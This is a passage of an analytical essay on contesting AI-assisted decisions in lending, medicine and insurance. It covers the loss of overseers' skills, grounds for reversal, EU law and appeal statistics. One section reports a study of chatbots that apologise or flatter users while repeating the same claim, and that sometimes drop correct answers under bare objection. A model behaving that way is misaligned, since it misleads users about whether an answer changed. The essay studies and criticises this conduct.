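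It is weaker for the skills people use to supervise the adviser. The officer in the earlier example is right in 70 of 100 cases. She disagrees with a 90%-accurate system in 34 of the 100, including seven of the ten it gets wrong. If her skill declined until she was right only half the time, and her judgements were still independent of the system's, they would disagree in 50 cases, including only five of its errors. A bank that re-examines disagreements would then review 16 more files and find two fewer mistakes.

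As with checking, the person who gives up a skill may not be the one harmed by its loss. A patient who leaves radiology to others relies on them to keep up their skills.

Anthropic says that remembering the exact syntax of a command is likely to matter less as AI writes more code, but that people who oversee the code still need to read it, find out why it fails and understand the principles well enough to judge whether its design is suitable. The quiz concentrated on these skills, and the AI group did worst at finding errors.

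A loan officer could stop working out how much weight to give each debt, but she would still need to read a payslip, notice when the system has misread one, recognise an applicant unlike those in its test cases, and know what information might change the result. She would also need a fair idea of when her own judgement is worth acting on. Not every officer needs all these skills, but somebody at the bank does. A bank that trains its juniors entirely on the system's recommendations may eventually have no experienced reviewers.

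Officers can keep such skills without making worse decisions by judging a sample of cases before they see the recommendation, then using the system as usual. This takes some time but gives the bank a regular test of their unaided judgment. Trainers can also plant errors for people to find. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes an exercise in which students worked with deliberately faulty AI code. They reported practising how to read, trace and repair programs that looked plausible, although about 64% said they understood their own code better than code from an AI. These are survey answers, and it would take a test to show whether the exercise made the students better at finding faults.

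## What it takes to contest a recommendation

A bank can keep its officers skilled and its system well tested and still refuse some people by mistake. Someone wrongly refused may not care how the system works, as long as she can get the decision reversed. On this view, being able to correct an error matters more than understanding the system, and openness should help people correct errors.

Many guidelines call for explainable AI. In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, Ploug and Holm (2020) interpret this as a call for "effective contestability" in medicine. A patient should learn enough about an AI diagnosis to contest it, which may be much less than a full account of how the system reached it. They consider a bare right to object empty, because saying "I disagree" does little for a patient who can't say what is wrong. In *Right to Contest AI Diagnostics*, they argue that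 the right to contest a diagnosis should determine how transparent medical AI has to be.

### Contesting, recourse and justification

Huang and Grote point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that contestability, recourse and the justification of the model as a whole also differ in who has to supply the information.

| | What the applicant might say | Who has to show what |
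|---|---|---|
| Contestability | "This refusal was a mistake." | She has to find evidence of an error |
| Recourse | "What should I change before I apply again?" | The bank has to name changes that would work |
| Justification | "The bank shouldn't use this model at all." | The developer and the bank have to show that the model is reliable and fair |

A bank can be justified in using a model that is wrong about a particular applicant. If the model is right for 95% of applicants, she needs a reason to think she is among the other 5%.

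Confusing recourse with contestability can harm her. Suppose the bank tells her it would approve the loan if she earned 300 dollars more a month. This advice is useful if the bank's record of her salary is correct. If the record is 400 dollars a month too low, she already earns enough, and she may spend a year looking for a better-paid job that she doesn't need to get the loan.

Recourse is usually cooperative, since the bank loses little by telling a rejected applicant how to qualify. But contesting a decision is adversarial, because a bank that admits a mistake may lose trust or have to pay compensation, so it has a reason to choose disclosures that don't reveal its errors.

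Huang and Grote also distinguish evidence good enough to start a review from evidence good enough to overturn the decision. They define contestability by the lower standard. But a review helps the applicant only if it can lead to a reversal, so the higher standard matters too.

For simplicity, they assume that a machine makes the whole decision. With an advisory system, a loan officer may correct the system's mistake or add one of her own. If an applicant proves that the system misread the applicant's salary, the officer may reply that she would have refused the loan anyway. So the applicant also needs to know how the recommendation affected the officer's decision.

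### A wrongly recorded income

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) gives exact definitions of a mistaken decision. Suppose a bank approves a loan only if a model estimates the probability of repayment at above 0.70. The bank has recorded one applicant's income wrongly, and the model's estimate for her is 0.66. With the correct income, it would be 0.74.

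Let p(x) be the true probability that a person with features x repays, and let p̂(x) be the model's estimate of it. The bank's recorded features x̃ may differ from the person's true features x.

| Decision | Rule | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | Approve if p̂(x̃) > 0.70 | 0.66, so refuse |
| Epistemically correct | Approve if p(x) > 0.70 | 0.74 if the model is accurate, so approve |
| Normatively correct | Approve if she would in fact repay | Nobody knows yet |

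A loan decision is epistemically contestable if it differs from the one the applicant's true features support, and normatively contestable if it differs from the one her actual behaviour would support. A decision can be contestable in one sense but not the other. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant whose true probability of repaying is 0.74. Of 100 such applicants, about 26 would default. If she is one of them, the refusal saves the bank money, but she still has a sound complaint because the bank's own rule required it to approve her.

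These definitions cover whether the bank met its own standards, not whether those standards are right. An applicant with a correct score of 0.66 may think the 0.70 cutoff is too strict, but that is a different kind of objection, as is a complaint about age discrimination. If older applicants do default more often, a refusal because of age could be epistemically correct and still be unfair or illegal. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can contest decisions on such ethical grounds but don't address those objections.

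### Grounds for reversal

The misrecorded income is an example of wrong data, the first of three grounds on which Freiesleben and colleagues think a decision-maker should reverse a decision. The applicant has to prove her true income, and the correction has to change the result. If it raised her score only to 0.69, the refusal would stand. The bank could not object that 0.74 is only an estimate without doubting the model it uses for everyone else.

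To contest a recommendation because it rests on incorrect data, a loan applicant needs to see the data the bank holds about her and find out what the model would recommend with the correct figures. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant whom a bank refuses because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. A counterfactual explanation would expose the mistake only if it happened to mention that ratio. They suggest that the bank simply ask applicants to confirm their records.

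Another ground is that equally good models disagree about her. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from. Different choices can produce models that do equally well in tests but treat some applicants differently. Suppose a bank trains 100 such models, and 60 refuse her while 40 approve her. Either the 60 or the 40 must be wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong. In general, the chance is at least the smaller of the two shares.

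This is a good reason to look at her file again, but a weak reason to approve the loan. The smaller share can never exceed half, so the calculation can't show that a refusal is more likely to be wrong than right. Even when the models agree, they may all wrongly refuse the same person if they were all trained on data that misrepresents seasonal workers. The bank also has to draw the models at random and train enough of them. With only two, an applicant whom the bank's method would approve half the time has a 50% chance of being told that the models agree.

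The remaining ground for contesting a recommendation is decisive evidence that the model did not consider, such as a letter confirming a permanent job. A score of 0.66 means the odds of repayment are about 1.9 to 1, and a score of 0.70 means they are about 2.3 to 1. The letter is therefore enough to raise the score from 0.66 to 0.70 if such letters are a little over 1.2 times as common among people who repay as among otherwise similar people who default. Someone with a score of 0.30 would need evidence more than five times as common among people who repay to reach 0.70.

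The bank's model can't supply these ratios if its training data didn't include such letters. The applicant then has to argue her case, and Freiesleben and colleagues expect her to negotiate with the bank. They think banks should be most willing to listen when a model predicts poorly or its prediction for the applicant is very uncertain.

They support this ground with a proof that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. The proof holds at a threshold of 0.50, but not at every threshold. Suppose a bank uses a threshold of 0.70, and 200 applicants each have a repayment probability of 0.72. The bank approves them all, and 56 default. New evidence then divides them into 100 people at 0.69 and 100 at 0.75. The bank refuses the first group, including 69 people who would have repaid, and approves the second, of whom 25 default. The number of wrong decisions rises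 from 56 to 94. The bank may still come out ahead, because a threshold of 0.70 implies that a default costs it about 2.3 times as much as turning away a good customer, but most of the extra errors fall on applicants.

The case for letting refused applicants add evidence still holds. Anyone whose probability of repaying rises above 0.70 is more likely to repay than to default, so approving them reduces the expected number of errors. But the reviewer has to allow for applicants submitting mostly evidence in their own favour.

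### Why an explanation may show only an error nearby

Explanations are supposed to help people spot mistakes by revealing conflicts with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues found such a conflict in a decision tree they trained using 1,000 German credit records. The tree refused someone who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. Asking for slightly more money should hardly make a person more creditworthy.

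If the applicant's refused request and the approved counterfactual deserve the same answer, the model must be wrong about one of them. But the bank could reply that the approval was the mistake and that it should have refused both. The counterfactual therefore shows that the model makes an error close to the applicant's case, but not that it was wrong about her.

Feature weights establish even less. For the same applicant, LIME, which fits a simple model around a single case, gave the loan amount a positive weight. If larger loans are less likely to be repaid, some of the model's estimates for similar cases must be wrong, but the decisions may all be right. Suppose another applicant's true probability of repayment is 0.60 for a smaller loan and 0.59 for a larger one, and a model estimates 0.62 and 0.64. The estimate rises while the true probability falls, but all four probabilities are below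 0.70, so refusal is correct for both loans.

These arguments assume that the person's common sense is right, but it is often wrong. A 17-year-old and an 18-year-old may have nearly identical files, but only one is old enough to sign the contract. A very high income may come from unstable self-employment.

Freiesleben and colleagues make a similar argument about Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which a model nearly always gives the same decision. An anchor might show that a model refuses people with a certain type of account who want a long loan, while the applicant believes that good savings are enough for approval. The paper concludes that this conflict, too, reveals only an error somewhere near her case. But if good savings are enough and she has them, the refusal itself is wrong. The paper's counterexample avoids this problem by using a person who doesn't have good savings.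 Even when the refusal is wrong, the anchor adds little, because the applicant could make the same complaint knowing only the rule about savings, her own savings and the refusal.

A model's error on a case similar to someone's own may be enough to start a review under Huang and Grote's lower standard. It is weak evidence even for that, because most models make some errors on cases similar to almost anyone's. The decision tree with the odd loan amounts was right 68% of the time in testing, slightly less often than if it had approved everyone.

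### Letting people ask the model more than once

Counterfactuals are more useful when the complaint is about discrimination, as the example of the 55-year-old loan applicant showed. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, who would have got the job with one more year of experience. He would also have got it if he were white. The second counterfactual is strong evidence that he was wronged, and he doesn't have to show that his qualifications predict success.

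An employer that has to disclose only one counterfactual can choose the harmless one about experience. Even an honest employer may not know which one a person needs. A woman who isn't white might still have been rejected if she were white, or if she were a man, but not if she were a white man. To find this out, someone has to test the features in combination. With two features that each have one alternative, there are three combinations to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

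People may also need outside knowledge to use a counterfactual. In another of the paper's examples, a model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and that he would not be if he ate meat. The prediction is reasonable for most vegans, who may get too little iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the same reasoning probably doesn't apply to him. He can make this argument only if he knows how diet, iron and fatigue are related.

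Huang and Grote propose letting people query the model several times and choose what to change each time. A loan applicant could enter her correct salary, then a different age, then both. She could also consult a model card, a short document that describes how developers built and tested the model and might list the features that usually matter most. A case worker with legal and statistical knowledge could help her choose what to ask.

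Letting an applicant test her own counterfactuals would make it harder for the bank to hide an embarrassing one, but each answer reveals something about the model. With enough answers, someone could reconstruct the model or infer private information, so the bank has to limit the number of queries. The applicant then has to decide whether to use hers on her most plausible suspicions or spread them across many features. Well-informed applicants might also learn how to game the system, which could increase existing inequalities. Huang and Grote leave open how far these drawbacks are acceptable.

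Repeated queries work well for finding wrong data and discrimination, but they don't help with evidence the model doesn't use. If the model has no input for a new employment contract, the applicant has no input to change and has to take the contract to a person.

### What a patient would need to know

Ploug and Holm identify four dimensions of an AI diagnosis that a patient should be able to contest, and 13 items of information she needs to do so.

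| What the patient may contest | What she needs to know |
|---|---|
| Use of her data | The types of data used and where they came from |
| Possible bias | The training data, who labelled them, and any tests for bias |
| Performance | How accurate the system is, how testers measured this, the key indicators in her case, the alternatives, and what would lead to a new decision |
| Division of labour | What the AI did, what the staff did, and who is responsible |

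Not every patient needs all 13 items, and most will probably be satisfied with their doctor's explanation. But the doctor must always tell patients that an AI system gave advice, because a patient who doesn't know this can't ask about it.

Much of this information is about the system as a whole, and Huang and Grote would place it under justification. It can still matter to an individual decision, since a patient from a group that was missing from the training data has a reason to ask for a second opinion. The list is less useful for finding a wrong entry, because it gives the types of data but not the values. The patient would learn that the system used a blood test, but not that the hospital had entered someone else's result.

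In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) argue that current explanation methods don't answer many of the questions patients reasonably ask. A patient might ask what other diagnoses the doctor considered, or why her neighbour has the same symptoms and a different diagnosis. Explanation programs mostly identify the inputs that mattered, whereas a doctor can say why one illness fits the symptoms better than another. Ploug and Holm think some requests for an explanation are attempts to contest the result. A patient who says she expected a different diagnosis may want someone to reconsider the one she got, and a list of inputs won't satisfy her.

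### Contesting weighted arguments

Some researchers build systems out of arguments, so that people can challenge a result by challenging the arguments behind it. In *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) study systems in which each claim has a starting score between 0 and 1, and other arguments support or attack it.

Suppose the claim is that the bank should refuse a loan, and it starts at 0.5. Irregular earnings support it with a strength of 0.8, and a record of paying rent on time attacks it with a strength of 0.6. One way to combine these numbers is a rule called DF-QuAD. With one supporter and one attacker, it works as follows:

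1. Subtract each strength from 1, which gives 0.2 for the support and 0.4 for the attack.
2. Subtract the support's figure from the attack's: 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2.
3. Because the result is positive, move the claim 20% of the way from 0.5 to 1, which gives 0.6.

The applicant then provides records of several more years of rent payments, and the reviewer raises the attack to 0.9. The difference is now 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, which is negative, so the claim's score moves 10% of the way from 0.5 to 0, which gives 0.45. If the bank refuses only when the score is above 0.5, she gets the loan.

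She could also add an argument. The rule multiplies the attackers' figures from the first step, so a second attack of 0.5 alongside the original 0.6 gives 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. This balances the support and returns the claim to 0.5.

Yin and colleagues also give each link between arguments a weight, which multiplies the argument's strength. If the rent record has a strength of 0.9 but a weight of two-thirds, it counts as 0.6. The applicant can therefore dispute how strong an argument is or how much it should matter. The paper's method starts from a desired score, measures how sensitive the claim's score is to each weight, and adjusts the weights step by step until the claim reaches the desired score.

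This makes sense for film recommendations, one of the paper's main examples, because viewers are the best judges of how much they care about acting. It would be a bad way to settle a loan dispute, since every applicant would want weights that lead to approval. A loan reviewer needs evidence for changing a weight, and the rule doesn't supply any or show that 0.8 was a reasonable figure for irregular earnings.

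The main advantage of this design is that the arguments produce the score, so a successful challenge to an argument changes the score. The advantage disappears if a separate model makes the recommendation and the bank adds the arguments afterwards, because the applicant could then successfully challenge every argument without affecting the refusal.

### When a user disagrees with a chatbot

Someone who disagrees with a chatbot usually tells the chatbot so. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) tested how 14 language models respond to such objections. The models answered 210 questions in areas such as health, law and history. The researchers then sent prewritten objections, ranging from mild doubt to "That's completely false", and collected 32,340 replies.

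The models kept their original claim in 65.0% of replies, softened it in 18.4%, dropped it in 15.1% and replaced it with another in 1.5%. They validated the user in 85.1% of replies, for example by apologising or praising the objection, and openly pushed back in only 2.3%. About a third of the replies contained an apology, and 58.7% of those kept the claim. A user can't reliably tell from an apology whether the answer has changed, and she may think the chatbot has corrected an answer it has only repeated.

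Another language model sorted the replies into these categories, and it agreed with a human expert on what had happened to the claim in 71% of cases. Much of the difficulty was in telling how far a model had revised its claim, so the split between kept and softened claims is less certain than the one between kept and dropped claims.

On factual questions, about 96% of the models' first answers were correct, so nearly all the objections to them were mistaken and the models were usually right to keep their answers. There is no such figure for requests for advice, to which the models often responded by referring the user to someone else, in 57.3% of replies about health and 49.4% about law. A referral is useful to someone who can see a doctor, but it doesn't answer her objection.

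The models also differed greatly. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, and a small DeepSeek model did so in about 40%. An adviser that gives in to every objection is no more contestable than one that never gives in, though it may look more open to challenge. In the earlier example, the officer is right in 70 of 100 cases and the system in 90. They disagree in 34 cases, and the system is right in 27 of these and the officer in the other 7. Suppose she objects every time they disagree and accepts the system's final answer.

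| How the system responds | Right final answers |
|---|---|
| Never gives in | 90 |
| Always gives in | 70 |
| Gives in to 6 of the 7 sound objections and 3 of the 27 mistaken ones | 93 |

Always giving in does worse here than never giving in because the officer is less accurate than the system. If she were the more accurate of the two, always giving in would do better, but she would still learn nothing from the reply, because she would get the same one whether or not her objection was sound. Similarly, a bank that reversed every loan refusal on request would reward people for complaining, whether or not they were likely to repay.

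The objections in the study contained no evidence, so the results can't show whether the models recognise a good reason to change their answer. To test that, researchers would have to raise sound and unsound objections to both right and wrong answers. Alnasser and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models do poorly at this. In one study, models reversed about 46% of their answers when a user merely asked whether they were sure, and their accuracy fell.

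### A test of meaningful contestation

A bank can offer an appeal form without giving anyone a real chance of a reversal. Whether an applicant can contest a refusal in practice depends on five conditions.

| Condition | What it means for the loan applicant | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Usable information | She sees the salary the bank recorded and what the correct one would change | The bank tells her only that income counted for 25% |
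| Recognised grounds | The bank accepts wrong data, discrimination and overlooked evidence as reasons to reconsider | The bank checks only whether staff followed the procedure |
| A reviewer able to reverse | Someone can examine her payslip and approve the loan | The reviewer can only run the system again on the same data |
| Time before harm | The answer arrives while she can still buy the house | The seller finds another buyer first |
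| A reasoned reply | She learns what the reviewer checked and why it did or didn't change the result | The bank apologises and repeats the refusal |

She needs all five conditions to hold to have a real chance of a reversal. If each one holds independently for 80% of the people a bank wrongly refuses, only about 33% of those people have that chance.

*Contestable AI for criminal intelligence analysis* describes a framework by Alfrink and colleagues that includes some of the same elements, such as explanations and requests for human review. The framework also includes tools that let outsiders examine a system, which could reveal errors that no applicant can see from her own file. For example, an auditor who sees 50 misread salaries may find a software fault that looks like a clerical slip in any single file.

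An applicant can meet this test while understanding very little about the model. She has to know what the bank recorded about her and what would count as a reason to change its decision. The reviewer needs to understand much more, because she has to judge whether new evidence outweighs the recommendation. A reviewer who has only learned to follow the system can enter a corrected salary and accept the new result, but she won't know what to do with a letter about a permanent job.

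## Whether contesting changes decisions in practice

A loan applicant in the European Union can find out quite a lot about why a bank refused her, but it is harder to make the bank reconsider, especially if a loan officer made the final decision. Her rights come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and the AI Act of 2024, parts of which do not apply yet.

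### Seeing the data and the logic

Article 15 of the GDPR lets the applicant ask the bank for a copy of the personal data it holds about her. The bank normally has a month to reply and can take two more if the request is complex. If the bank has recorded her salary wrongly, Article 16 entitles her to a correction. These rights apply whether a person or a machine made the decision. But they don't oblige the bank to reconsider the loan, and if she is buying a house, the seller may not wait three months for the bank to reply.

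Article 15 also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, at least those that fall under Article 22. Article 22 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It makes exceptions for decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

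An applicant can demand that a person look at her case if the decision to refuse her was made "solely" by software. She may have no such right if an officer refused her on the software's advice, even if the officer barely read the file.

In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case in which a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA explained only in general terms how it calculated scores, treated the details as a trade secret, and argued that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

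The Court was worried that nobody would have to explain the score. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would owe no explanation, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

In 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court set out what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their data into the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. A firm that claims trade secrecy must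 give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

The Court was asking for an account of what caused the decision. A justification written afterwards would not satisfy it, however sensible, and LIME's weights might not either, because they describe a simple approximation of the model. The Court suggested explaining how different data would have changed the decision. That explanation may not reveal a wrongly recorded salary, so an applicant should also ask for a copy of her data.

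Article 22 itself may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. The digital rights network EDRi, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), welcomed an early compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, because it appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported the next day that talks with the European Parliament would begin only once Parliament had agreed its own position, so Article 22 was still in its original form.

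The same negotiations could weaken Article 15. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the Council's text would let an organisation treat a request as excessive if it could show "an abusive intention", for example when someone sends many near-identical requests only to cause harm. That shouldn't stop an applicant who wants to check her salary, though a bank might try to apply the definition too broadly.

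### The AI Act and its postponement

Article 86 of the AI Act applies even when an officer is involved and the decision isn't based "solely" on automated processing. It covers decisions an organisation makes based on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess creditworthiness. If such a decision significantly affects someone, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The applicant could then learn how the recommendation affected the officer.

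Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles a person to an explanation but not a review. It also covers only systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses such as credit, hiring and public benefits. Most diagnostic AI is instead high-risk because it falls under the rules on medical devices, so a patient usually can't use Article 86 to question an AI diagnosis.

Article 14 protects the applicant less directly, by requiring developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on that output too much.

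*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which contains Article 14. The section will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. The reasons given in the preamble are late technical standards and delays in setting up national bodies. The Omnibus did not amend Article 86, which is outside Chapter III and so kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026.

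Article 86 may be of little use before December 2027, because the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk start to apply only then. Under the amended Article 111, if a system is already in use on that date, the Act applies to its operators only once the system's design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A private bank that installs a credit model in mid-2027 and never significantly changes its design could argue that it owes nobody an explanation under Article 86.

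### When an officer nearly always agrees

These laws leave a gap when an officer formally makes the decision but nearly always follows the system.

| Provision | Does it apply if an officer decides? | What the applicant gets |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15, personal data | Yes | A copy of what the bank recorded |
| GDPR Article 15, logic | Clearly so only if the recommendation counts as an automated decision | An account of how the system used her data |
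| GDPR Article 22 | Only if the recommendation counts as an automated decision | Human intervention and a chance to contest |
| AI Act Article 14 | Yes, from December 2027 | Better conditions for the officer, but no claim of her own |
| AI Act Article 86 | Yes, for Annex III systems | An explanation of the system's role |

The applicant's right to a second look may therefore depend on how much of the decision was the officer's own. The SCHUFA ruling helps, but it concerned an outside agency, and the Court did not define how strongly a lender must draw on a score for Article 22 to apply. Its reasoning could extend to a bank's own system, although a bank can at least explain a model it owns. European data protection authorities advised in 2018 that token human involvement does not take a decision outside Article 22, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

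How often the officer agrees with the system doesn't show whether the officer is checking its recommendations. Suppose a system is right in 97 of 100 cases, and two officers each follow it 97 times. One reads every file and rejects the three wrong recommendations, while the other reads nothing and rejects three at random. To tell them apart, a court would need to know how long they spend on each file, what they look at and whether they notice planted errors. The bank has this information or could collect it, but the applicant has no way to collect it.

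Consumer loans are a partial exception. Under the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, a borrower can ask the lender to review its decision whenever the credit assessment involved automated processing, even if an officer made the decision. The directive does not cover mortgages, jobs or public benefits.

Ben Green doubts that human oversight is much of a safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that rely on it. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, while others require human discretion or "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people can't provide the oversight these policies expect, citing experiments in which people followed bad advice and overrode good advice. He also argues that the policies do harm by making flawed systems look safe. An agency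 can justify adopting a poor algorithm by pointing to the official who is supposed to catch its errors, then blame that official when errors get through.

The experiments on overreliance give Green a good deal of support, although people did catch some of the errors. Institutions have also used human involvement as a defence in real cases. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) describes how a faulty facial recognition match in Detroit led to a false accusation against a woman who was eight months pregnant. The police chief blamed "poor investigative work", not the technology. UnitedHealth, an American insurer facing a class action over its use of an algorithm, has stressed that the tool only advises the people who decide. Pi and colleagues accept that blaming the human is sometimes right, but an outsider will often find it hard to tell when it is.

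Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the case before the agency adopted the system. A bank could similarly test whether its officers catch the system's errors before counting the officers as a safeguard. Article 14 gives officers the means to overrule the system, but someone still has to find out whether they do so well.

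### What happens when people appeal

American health insurance has unusually detailed figures on what happens when people challenge refusals. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and some disabled Americans. They often require prior authorisation, which means the insurer will cover care only if it has approved it first. Some insurers use AI to review requests, but the figures cover all denials, whether or not AI was involved. They show how an appeals process performs, but not how accurate AI advice is.

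KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed about 470,000 of the denials (11.5%), and insurers fully or partly overturned about 380,000 of those (80.7%). Nobody appealed the remaining 3.6 million or so.

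KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of the non-urgent denials that people appealed. Insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received, so there is no 2025 figure for the share of denials that people appealed. The difference between the earlier overturn rate of 80.7% and the 2025 rate may not reflect a real decline, because the 2025 figure leaves out smaller insurers and urgent requests, and KFF weighted it by enrolment.

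The averages don't show the large differences between kinds of care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) brings together the findings of the US health department's inspector general on three kinds of care that patients may need after a hospital stay.

| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
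| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |

Appeals reversed 13% of all denials for the two kinds of hospital care and 17% for skilled nursing (the product of the last two columns). These shares are similar even though the success rates of appeals differed greatly. Denials delayed the requested care by five or six days on average, which can affect a patient's recovery. Many patients also pay a daily charge while they wait in hospital.

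These appeals mostly concern whether a patient needs the care, which a doctor can document without knowing how the insurer reached its decision. That supports the view that people can contest a decision successfully without understanding the system behind it. But patients have an advantage that many loan applicants lack, because a professional who knows the case has already recommended the care.

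Outside review may also help appeals succeed. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its denial, the case automatically goes to an independent body. Medicaid managed care plans, which cover people on low incomes, and plans sold on federal insurance marketplaces have no such automatic step. Their insurers overturned 47% and 43% of appealed denials, respectively, in 2025. According to KFF, the inspector general suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers examine appeals more carefully. The patients and services also differ between these markets, so independent review may explain only part of the gap in overturn rates.

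### What appeal figures say about errors

The fact that nobody appealed 88.5% of denials doesn't show that most denials were correct, because patients may have other reasons not to appeal. A patient may not know that she can appeal, or may be too ill to do it. She may pay for the care herself, or her doctor may suggest something else.

People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the success of about 80% of appeals doesn't mean that about 80% of all denials were wrong. The two invented situations below each have 1,000 denials and produce the same appeal figures, assuming that every appeal reaches the right result.

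| | Few wrong denials | Many wrong denials |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 150 | 600 |
| Wrong denials appealed and reversed | 93 (62%) | 93 (15.5%) |
| Correct denials appealed and upheld | 22 of 850 | 22 of 400 |
| Share of denials appealed | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 81% | 81% |
| Wrong denials nobody appeals | 57 | 507 |

On the same assumption, the real figures for 2024 put the error rate between about 9% (0.115 × 0.807), if every unappealed denial was correct, and about 98%, if every one was wrong. The appeals data can't narrow this range.

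Even the minimum is uncertain, because a reversal doesn't always mean that the insurer made a mistake. If the original request lacked a necessary document, the denial may have been reasonable on the evidence available, even though the patient needed the care. KFF also suggests that insurers may give in to avoid independent review, since losing there lowers a plan's public quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals can do this and keep denying similar requests.

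HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers 19 insurers' decisions on skilled nursing in June 2024. The insurers overturned 95% of the denials that were appealed. The inspector general takes this as a sign that some patients were wrongly refused necessary care, and as a reason for concern about the denials nobody appealed. The contractor naviHealth, which belongs to UnitedHealth, processed half of the requests. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that processed requests themselves, and insurers overturned 97% of its denials that were appealed. The class action against UnitedHealth concerns a prediction tool from naviHealth, but the inspector general does not attribute these denials to AI.

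Reviewing a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed, gives a much better estimate of the error rate than even hundreds of thousands of appeals, because patients don't choose which cases are reviewed. The inspector general had done this before, with 250 denials from one week in June 2019, and reported in 2022 that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The data are old and don't isolate AI either.

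### How institutions respond to challenges

Appeals of this kind follow an established procedure. The institution's reaction matters more where no procedure exists, or where people object to the whole system. Pi and colleagues analysed 43 cases in which identifiable people or groups made specific demands of those responsible for an AI system. They found the cases in an AI incident database, earlier research and news reports, and identified six ways institutions resisted.

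| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions |
| Deny or play down the harm | Arkansas officials pointed to people who received more home care under a new algorithm, although nearly half of recipients had large cuts |
| Restrict ways to complain | Arkansas argued that people had to exhaust the state's own procedures before they could go to court |
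| Defend the algorithm | Boris Johnson, then prime minister, called the UK's 2020 exam-grading system "robust" |
| Keep information secret | Idaho claimed that its formula for disabled people's care budgets was a trade secret |
| Concede little, or late | Arkansas adjusted individual cases while resisting changes to the algorithm |

Institutions that resist complaints don't always succeed. The Arkansas Supreme Court, for example, rejected the state's argument that people had to exhaust its procedures before suing, and officials eventually abandoned the algorithm. But fighting that resistance takes time and money, and the people who complain usually have less of both than the institution does.

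In the Idaho case, the state claimed that its formula was a trade secret, which prevented the people affected from examining it. They argued instead that the state had cut their support without giving them a meaningful chance to contest the cuts, so they did not have to prove exactly what was wrong with the formula. They succeeded, and in 2017 a court ordered the state to replace the system. Fourteen years after the dispute began, Idaho had still not fully done so.

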